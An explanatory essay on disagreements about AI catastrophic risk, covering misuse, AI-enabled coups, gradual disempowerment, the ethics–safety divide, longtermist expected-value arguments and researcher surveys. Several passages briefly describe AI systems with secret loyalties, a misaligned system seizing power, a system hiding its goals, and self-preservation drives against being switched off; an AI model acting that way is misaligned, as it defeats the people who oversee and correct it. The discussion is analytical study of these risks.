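Other accounts of catastrophe don't require AI to turn against the people who use it. Misuse is the most familiar. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that discussions of AI risk focus largely on misuse and abrupt takeover. In cases of misuse, a user asks for help with a cyberattack or a new pathogen, and the AI complies. The AI need not surpass human experts to be dangerous, because it can give ordinary people some of an expert's abilities. Kasirzadeh cites research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals into whether drug-discovery technology could help create poisons resembling the nerve agent VX.

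The threat in *AI-enabled coups* is also human. Dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI that replaced them could be loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could also give its systems a secret loyalty, which each generation would build into the next until the systems reached the military. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan a coup or design weapons. Making AI obedient would worsen this danger unless someone also controlled whom it obeyed. *AI-enabled coups* treats the threat as about as important as an AI takeover but much more neglected. The two threats can also combine. One reader objected that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with the power to carry it out, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself.

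Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could lead to a catastrophe that nobody planned, even if each AI system follows its instructions faithfully. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work to function. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose their income and their bargaining power. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to its citizens. The obvious remedy is to support citizens with the proceeds, but that makes them dependent on the state and gives it more power over them. Companies and countries that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't.

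The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a more general distinction between decisive and accumulative views of AI risk. On the decisive view, AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline through abrupt, large-scale events. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her example of the accumulative view, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries too divided to help one another go to war.

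Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains how a collapse could become global better than it explains why recovery would be impossible, and the world recovered from much of the disruption COVID-19 caused.

These accounts change what people would have to do. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a perfect method for aligning individual AI systems would not prevent disaster. If a coup is the main danger, governments should watch AI executives and heads of state as closely as the AI systems. So the field's views of what could go wrong differ substantially.

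Views within AI safety vary less on how powerful AI will become. If AI never outperforms people at most work, institutions will still need people, gradual disempowerment will stall, and coup plotters will still need human soldiers and officials. *AI-enabled coups* assumes systems better than top human experts at skills such as weapons development and hacking, and its illustrative story begins in 2030. Misuse and Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse depend less on AI becoming this powerful, since weaker systems could cause much of the harm. They are therefore better evidence that someone can doubt transformative AI and still worry about catastrophe.

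In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual accounts also share the assumption that AI progress continues without serious interruption. In his view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and they largely ignore the possibility of organised opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that competition would defeat those who resisted. But in Kasirzadeh's example, public unrest only hastens the collapse, which fits Jedlička's criticism.

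Jedlička proposes a danger he calls a social singularity, an upheaval that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. This account may differ most from the standard argument, because widespread belief in transformative AI could cause the harm even if the belief were wrong.

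### Objections to the whole approach

Other critics think the field focuses on the wrong problem. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers who work on AI's social harms objected that the letter emphasised speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

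*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains the reasoning behind this objection. If "safety" refers only to human extinction, then discrimination by police software isn't a safety issue, even for the people it harms. AI ethics researchers tend to trace such harms to existing inequality, which technology reflects and amplifies, so they doubt that technical fixes are enough. They also tend to give priority to people who already bear most of society's burdens, while safety researchers are more likely to add up benefits across everyone, including future generations. Someone could therefore accept that an AI takeover is possible and still think present harms deserve more attention. Ethics researchers also suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws regulators' attention away from issues such as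 copyright and surveillance.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants, for example, probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, and many of their victims were likely more intelligent than they were. One species usually eliminates another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its environment. AI does none of these on its own, because people supply its electricity and chips and build its data centres, and a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed them.

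Richards and colleagues admit that this dependence could end if machines took over everything from mining to chip manufacture. But they expect that to take a long time and to give people many opportunities to intervene. They would let some research on existential risk continue, but oppose making it a global priority, since money and attention are limited and other harms are already happening.

Safety researchers have several replies. One is that AI capabilities are growing at an unpredictable pace and nobody has a method for ensuring that AI's goals are compatible with ours, so working only on present harms does little to prevent a much larger disaster. The point about dependence is also reassuring only while it remains true, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years may expect automated factories soon afterwards. The opportunities to intervene help only if someone takes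 them. Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition gives a reason to doubt that anyone would, and a system that hid its goals might give no clear warning.

These replies are reasonable, but most depend on AI advancing quickly, so the argument about whether AI would turn on us is partly about timelines. Richards and colleagues have a strong case that existential risk can wait if mines, factories and power stations will need human workers for another fifty years, but a much weaker one if AI may run them within ten.

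### How the two camps describe each other

Bristow and colleagues use the capitalized terms "Ethics" and "Alignment" for two stereotypes rather than real groups. The stereotypical Ethics researcher cares about bias and inequality, thinks recent excitement about AI is unjustified, and rejects effective altruism. The stereotypical Alignment researcher cares about extinction, sees it as a technical problem, and thinks the excitement is justified. The paper is a conceptual study without a survey, so it shows what accusations people make but not how many people make them. Bristow and colleagues also withhold some of their references to protect individuals.

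Some Ethics critics claim that all concern about misalignment is rooted in eugenics. But critics who trace the field to a set of linked ideologies, including longtermism and transhumanism, acknowledge that nobody knows how many AI researchers endorse those ideologies. Some Alignment researchers have dismissed complaints about bias as arguments over status, or as political "pet issues". Ethics researchers say these dismissals ignore their expertise, while Alignment researchers complain that critics call them alarmists or cultists instead of answering their arguments.

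The misunderstandings may stem partly from differences in manners. An earlier version, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), reports anecdotes of Alignment people attending Ethics conferences and asking why researchers there dismissed the danger of rogue AI. Such direct questions may be normal among Alignment people, but the Ethics researchers felt interrogated.

The two groups agree on more than these exchanges suggest. Both want strong regulation, think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and seem to worry that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later. Many people fit neither stereotype. Kasirzadeh, for instance, argues that social harms and existential risk should be considered together.

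But Bristow and colleagues think that safety and ethics researchers really do disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build it, while ethics researchers consider it negligibly likely or impossible in the foreseeable future. People who reject the danger therefore tend to work in a separate field, with its own conferences and journals. The two groups have often had little real contact, though co-authorship records are a better test of that than impressions.

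## Expected-value and longtermist reasoning

Many safety researchers add up harms and benefits across everyone, including people not yet born. This practice combines expected value theory, a method for comparing options whose results are uncertain, with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Critics often treat the two as one idea, but a person can accept either and reject the other.

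To find an option's expected value, a person lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each (v) by its probability (p), and adds the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Under expected-value theory, the best option is the one whose possible outcomes have the highest total value after each is weighted by its probability. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million (0.10 × 8 billion). In one forecasting study, a group who thought such a catastrophe very unlikely estimated the chance at 0.12%, which gives 9.6 million expected deaths. These figures let people compare the catastrophe with smaller, more certain harms, but they don't predict the number of deaths, which would be either 8 billion or zero. Counting future generations multiplies both figures by the same factor, which is huge and disputed.

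### From Bostrom to strong longtermism

In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, implies that people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. A decade later he made a more cautious calculation that left out space settlement and digital minds. Thorstad quotes the result in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*: an existential catastrophe would still mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

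Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that a similar conclusion follows from many moral views. Strong longtermism holds that impact on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now, is the most important feature of what people do today. Greaves and MacAskill apply this to large choices, such as how a society spends money or which career a person chooses. They claim that in such choices, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

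The longtermist argument needs an estimate of how many people will ever live. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. That figure depends on small chances of very large futures, in which people settle other planets or conscious digital minds exist, so they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure corresponds to 10 billion people per century living on Earth for a million years. For comparison, mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

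| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing AI risk | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, AI safety is the only longtermist cause where spending does more good than buying mosquito nets, and it is also the cause with the weakest evidence. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence of how much good AI safety spending does. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. For anyone who expects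 humanity to stay on Earth, this case for longtermism therefore depends on the worry about AI, although people often describe longtermism as the reason the field worries about AI.

Some people don't think that creating happy people makes the world better, so they may not count extinction as a loss to the far future. AI still strengthens the longtermist argument for them, because a superintelligence that took power, or a dictator who used one to rule indefinitely, could leave a vast population whose lives go badly.

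The assumption that a person's welfare counts equally whenever they live is nearly essential to the longtermist argument. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the argument fails if future welfare is discounted even modestly just because it comes later. At 1% a year, an endless future is worth only about a hundred undiscounted years. Almost all moral philosophers reject such a discount, but in a survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

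### Predicting the far future

Most effects of an action become harder to foresee as time passes. If they fade quickly enough, the near future matters more than the far future, even if vastly more people will live then. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and, citing Tarsney, acknowledge that it is partly about the limits of knowledge. They accept that it holds for many decisions but not all, because some actions change the chance of reaching a state of the world that lasts extremely long, and that effect doesn't fade. Extinction is permanent, and a superintelligence that controlled the world might keep control for as long as civilisation lasted.

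This reply requires knowing which actions make a good state more likely. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval people who wanted to help the far future. These people might have spread Christianity by force and never considered speeding up the scientific revolution, and people today may be overlooking something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it can still be rational to act on one's best present estimate, as people do whenever they lack information. This answer shows that acting on the estimate is reasonable, but a medieval planner could have given it too, so it doesn't show that the estimate is good.

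The problem is practical in AI safety, where people disagree about whether working for a leading company makes disaster less likely or brings it closer. If people can't tell whether an action raises or lowers the risk, knowing how much is at stake in the future doesn't help them choose. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view is more convincing for research that only makes systems safer than for research that also makes them more capable.

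### Thorstad's corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad accepts that the future matters but disputes how the value of reducing existential risk is calculated. He argues that leading estimates confuse cumulative risk with period risk, ignore background risk and neglect population dynamics. Correcting these mistakes substantially lowers the value of preventing catastrophe, perhaps by enough to threaten the case for making it a priority.

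Cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, while period risk is the chance that it happens in a given period, such as this century. Reducing cumulative risk by a given amount is much harder than reducing this century's risk by the same amount, because humanity must also survive all the other centuries. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives could consist of a billion people per century for a billion years. Raising the chance of surviving that long by a millionth of one percentage point would make the chance at least that high, which over ten million centuries requires an average risk below about 1.8 in a million per century. Few people who worry about AI think this century's risk is anywhere near that low.

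Background risk is the danger that remains after people have dealt with a particular threat. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, counting both this century and the expected future after it. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains f × r × v/r, or f × v. Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth a tenth of one century, however high the risk is, or 1 billion lives if each century has 10 billion. If the risk is 10%, that reduction is one percentage point, and multiplying it by 10¹⁴ future lives instead gives a trillion lives, a thousand times as many.

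On this model, someone who thinks extinction is very likely in every century thus has less reason to value the distant future. Longtermists can reply that the present is a "time of perils", in which people can build weapons that might destroy them but haven't yet made themselves safe. If the danger later falls to almost nothing, surviving this century makes a very long future likely, and the expected value of reducing risk now is again very large. AI is one reason to expect the danger to fall. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that sufficiently advanced AI could remove or reduce many other risks to survival. On this argument, though, the astronomical value of AI safety depends on a further belief, that a well-behaved superintelligence would keep humanity safe for thousands of centuries.

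Greaves and MacAskill calculate future lives from how many people a planet or galaxy could support. This neglects population dynamics, meaning how populations grow and shrink. They mention in a note that richer societies tend to have fewer children, and that some people expect the population to decline indefinitely after about 2100. A smaller population would reduce the 10¹⁴ estimate roughly in proportion, but space settlement and digital minds could still outweigh that reduction if they are at all likely.

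### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Some people refuse to be guided by very small chances of very large gains, even if the expected-value calculations are right. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of giving 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

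Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for evaluating such gambles has at least one of three unpleasant features. It can be timid, meaning that an arbitrarily large gain is sometimes not worth a tiny increase in risk. It can be reckless, meaning that any certain benefit is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Or it can allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value theory is reckless if value has no upper limit, which is the case if each additional happy life adds as much value as the last.

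Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) accepts this result. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many happy lives. Expected value theory favours the research even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson acknowledges that this looks absurd, but doubts people's intuitions about small probabilities. He cites evidence that jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

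Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern the consequences of rejecting such gambles. For example, a theory might reject them by holding that extra good counts for less once the world already contains a lot of it. The better choice between two charities today could then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, although neither charity can affect them. Wilkinson finds this harder to believe than fanaticism. Tarsney argues, according to a summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, that people who doubt fanaticism should adopt a middle position instead of rejecting such gambles outright. On this view, a person's preferences may be incomplete, so rationality neither requires nor forbids the long shot.

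These puzzles matter less to AI safety than they first seem to, because the chance of an AI catastrophe might be 10%, which isn't tiny. The chance that one person's work or donation prevents it is tiny, however. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion could avert an existential catastrophe from AI with a probability of at least one in 100,000. They don't think it fanatical for a society to act on that chance, since people wear helmets to reduce the risk of death from cycling 35 miles, which is about one in a million. But a donor who gives $10,000 would have only a one in ten billion chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, especially for individuals. Yet a single voter or soldier is also very unlikely to change the outcome, and many people think they have a duty to take part when the outcome matters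 enough.

### Doubts about single probabilities

A different objection is that nobody can sensibly state the probabilities. Lohn (2026) makes this case in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Probability handles randomness well, but he argues that most of the uncertainty in AI risk is ignorance.

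Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three visible faces, one showing a star and the other two blank. A reasonable guess at the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three known faces has one. But the evidence guarantees only one star in six faces, so what Lohn calls Belief in a star is 1/6. Four faces might have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Without ignorance, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

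He suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. A person who says that p(doom) is 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and so think a catastrophe is fairly implausible. Or they might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because they have almost no evidence either way. In that case, the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 99.7%, since very little rules it out. Both sets of numbers give 25% because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same.

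The difference between ignorance and disbelief also affects how people combine expert opinions. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer is ignorance, combining them as independent sources gives a Belief of 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, a standard method gives about 4%. Someone who saw only the 15% and 20% in a survey could not tell which case applied.

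Lohn's method gives different answers, sometimes strange ones, depending on the rule used to combine evidence. He concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. Experts may even be worse at estimating them than at estimating probabilities, having had less practice. Lohn wants policymakers to supplement probability by asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

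Greaves and MacAskill address the related worry that an honest person would hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Their argument fails if that range includes sufficiently low estimates. With 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.001% chance that $1 billion would prevent it, spending on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. They think it is unreasonable to hold this combination of estimates, but admit that the issue is contentious, and they are less sure that it is unreasonable to include the combination in a range.

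Doubting precise probabilities doesn't necessarily make someone less worried. Lohn notes that great ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high Plausibility and so motivate more aggressive policy. His objection is outside the field's usual arguments, since most safety debates, including those over p(doom), compare single probabilities, and he had yet to see anyone explore Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. But the field has not ignored the criticism. Lohn reports that researchers who ran several AI forecasting studies now want to give more weight to alternatives like these.

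### Leaving out the far future

Much of the work in AI safety would still make sense if everyone in the field stopped counting future generations. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that spending $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone now alive.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by $1 billion, counting only people now alive | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- |
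| 10% | 8 million | $125 |
| 0.12% | 96,000 | about $10,400 |
| Mosquito nets, for comparison | 250,000 | $4,000 |

At a 10% risk, money spent on AI safety does about thirty times as much good as money spent on mosquito nets, even without counting people not yet born. The two are equally good when the risk is about 0.3%. Below that, a donor who wants to do the most good has to count future people to prefer AI safety. But a government might not need to, because rich countries often spend millions of dollars on safety for each life they expect to save. Both conclusions depend on the guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If it removed only 0.01%, the cost per life saved would be $12,500 at a 10% risk and about $1 million at a 0.12% risk.

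People can reject expected value theory and still want to reduce a 10% risk. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose others to grave danger without their consent would object to building a system that posed this risk, as would anyone who doesn't want their family to face a one in ten chance of death. Even 0.12% is more than a thousand times the risk that cyclists reduce by wearing helmets. Expected value matters more when people choose between AI safety and other good causes, and longtermism matters most when the probability is low.

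The case for narrowness is therefore weaker for longtermism than for the belief in near-term transformative AI. Longtermism helped draw people into the field and still affects where some of them give money, but disputes over takeoff, pausing and alignment would continue without it. It has also had persistent critics among its proponents' colleagues. The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that issued Greaves and MacAskill's paper, also issued Thorstad's and employed Thomas. Beckstead helped develop the longtermist argument before he wrote about its paradoxes. In *Against longtermism*, Masrani attacked an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper for telling people to ignore all the effects of their actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. That reading is too strong for the 2021 version, in which Greaves and MacAskill say that near-term benefits can be large but still tell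 people to look first at the far future when they make their largest choices.

### The same method, opposite advice

Expected value reasoning can also support building superintelligence quickly. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

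(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today if the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97%. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so people would also die while we wait.

Bostrom then assumes that safety improves with time, which makes some delay worthwhile. In most of his models the best delay is at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. Safety work may advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before release, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from moving quickly, so giving their interests extra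 weight makes the best date earlier. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself imply a policy, partly because a real pause could drive research underground or give a government too much power.

Bostrom's result depends on whom he counts. If superintelligence would save everyone who dies in a given year, delaying it by a year loses about 62 million lives. If only people alive today count, the delay must reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, a reduction of less than one in a million would be enough. Bostrom's 2003 calculation, which included future people, showed that even very long delays could be justified if they made humanity safer. His new paper leaves that perspective for later work, and in an online version he stresses that finding the best date, all things considered, requires taking other factors into account.

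*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, had found a similar trade-off, in which accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity and selfish people should accept more risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says the acceleration that Bostrom's paper supports is abhorrent in present circumstances. People who reason the same way can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the field's most urgent policy question.

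But both sides assume that superintelligence is possible and would transform human life. If successful AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, Bostrom's formula would put the highest acceptable risk at 33% rather than 97%. If it added none and made life no better, no risk would be acceptable, and there would be no reason to hurry.

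## Surveys comparing safety researchers with other AI researchers

The field's published arguments show which premises its best-known writers rely on, but not how many of their colleagues accept those premises. Survey respondents all answer the same questions, so surveys can help measure how widely safety researchers' answers vary and how they compare with those of AI researchers outside the field.

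### Safety researchers and their colleagues

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly compares safety researchers with other AI researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 answered. Most of the 1,090 had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

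Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the main objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Six of the statements appear below with each group's average rating.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap between safety researchers and academics, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
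| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.3 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.1 |

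For the first statement, the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average, was 1.19 across all respondents. The gap between safety researchers and academics is therefore (3.27 − 1.57) / 1.19, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and the gap with industry is about 1.7. Social scientists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large.

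Academics and people in industry expected self-preservation drives in AI almost as strongly as safety researchers did, even though much of the field's alarm depends on a closely related idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. The groups disagreed much more about whether AGI is near enough to worry about and whether people could switch off a misbehaving system.

The figures for safety researchers probably describe only seven people. Field doesn't give the number, but all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example, and 1.29 is 9/7), which would be a strange coincidence in a larger group. If there were seven, their scores on the statement that we can always turn AIs off add up to 9. The total would be 7 if all of them had strongly disagreed, so none agreed and at most one was neutral. By the same reasoning, at most one agreed that catastrophic risks are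 overstated. In the whole sample, 35% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second.

Even if 35% of all safety researchers trusted the off switch, a random sample of seven would include none of them about 5% of the time. This sample wasn't random, since most of its safety researchers had been through the same fellowship. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the two groups differ, but poor evidence of how much safety researchers differ among themselves.

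Field also found that people who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a bad system. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

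These views are loose tendencies. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also agreed with parts of both views. At least 20% must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated, since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second. They may think the danger is real but smaller than the most vocal people claim.

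Each respondent then read one of four short texts: an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. Most respondents had also had little contact with the field's ideas, and about 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew the idea well tended to be more worried, though the survey data can't establish whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

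### What AI researchers in general expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which ran in December 2024 and had its results published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts chose people by where they publish, not by what they study, so the results describe AI researchers in general.

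One question was when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The table shows the year by which respondents collectively gave this a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
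| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. So AI researchers in general have moved much closer to the safety field's view of timelines, though 2042 is still well after the dates the AI Futures Project's forecasters give.

Respondents also estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and the mean was 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

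People outside the field are therefore not mostly indifferent to catastrophe, but they rank it differently among their worries. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, the danger that the safety field focuses on most. When a separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still name another risk, such as deepfakes, as their main concern.

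AI researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Most (72%) wanted more research on AI safety, which suggests that many people who want faster progress also want it to be safer.

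Two newer surveys had similar results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They expected the worst harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, 28.2% named structural effects, such as economic disruption and the concentration of power, and a smaller share named misalignment.

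The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces its panel, which launched in November 2025 with 339 members, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. They answer monthly surveys, as do members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, expected it in 2047. The panel's definition is demanding: AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

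The panel's members disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the early results, gives their forecasts of whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81%, and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. The typical expert also expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. A reader who heard only from company leaders and safety researchers would miss much of this range.

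### How much safety researchers disagree

Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, asking what will happen, what people should do about it, and what mistakes the field has made. He found more opposition to standard views than he had expected, and thought the field was more divided than outsiders might suppose.

| Issue | One view | The other view |
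| --- | --- | --- |
| The first human-level AI | 7 expected something like today's large language models | 4 expected something quite different |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | 7 accepted the story to some degree | 2 explicitly rejected it |
| A sudden jump from automated AI research to superintelligence | 4 thought it likely | 1 thought it unlikely |
| Calling for a pause | 1 supported it | 3 thought it a mistake |
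| Reverse engineering neural networks to understand them | 6 thought it among the most promising research | 2 opposed it |

McLean didn't raise every issue with every person, so the rest of the 17 may have held either view or no view. But their disagreements were deep. Alex Turner thought that many assumptions behind the AI takeover story no longer hold, because language models usually understand what people want from a short request. He thought AI might take over, but only if a human told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in institutions such as banks and courts. People might then withdraw from the economy, as in a bank run, and she argued that trust is very hard to rebuild.

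Eight of the interviewees thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members didn't think independently enough.

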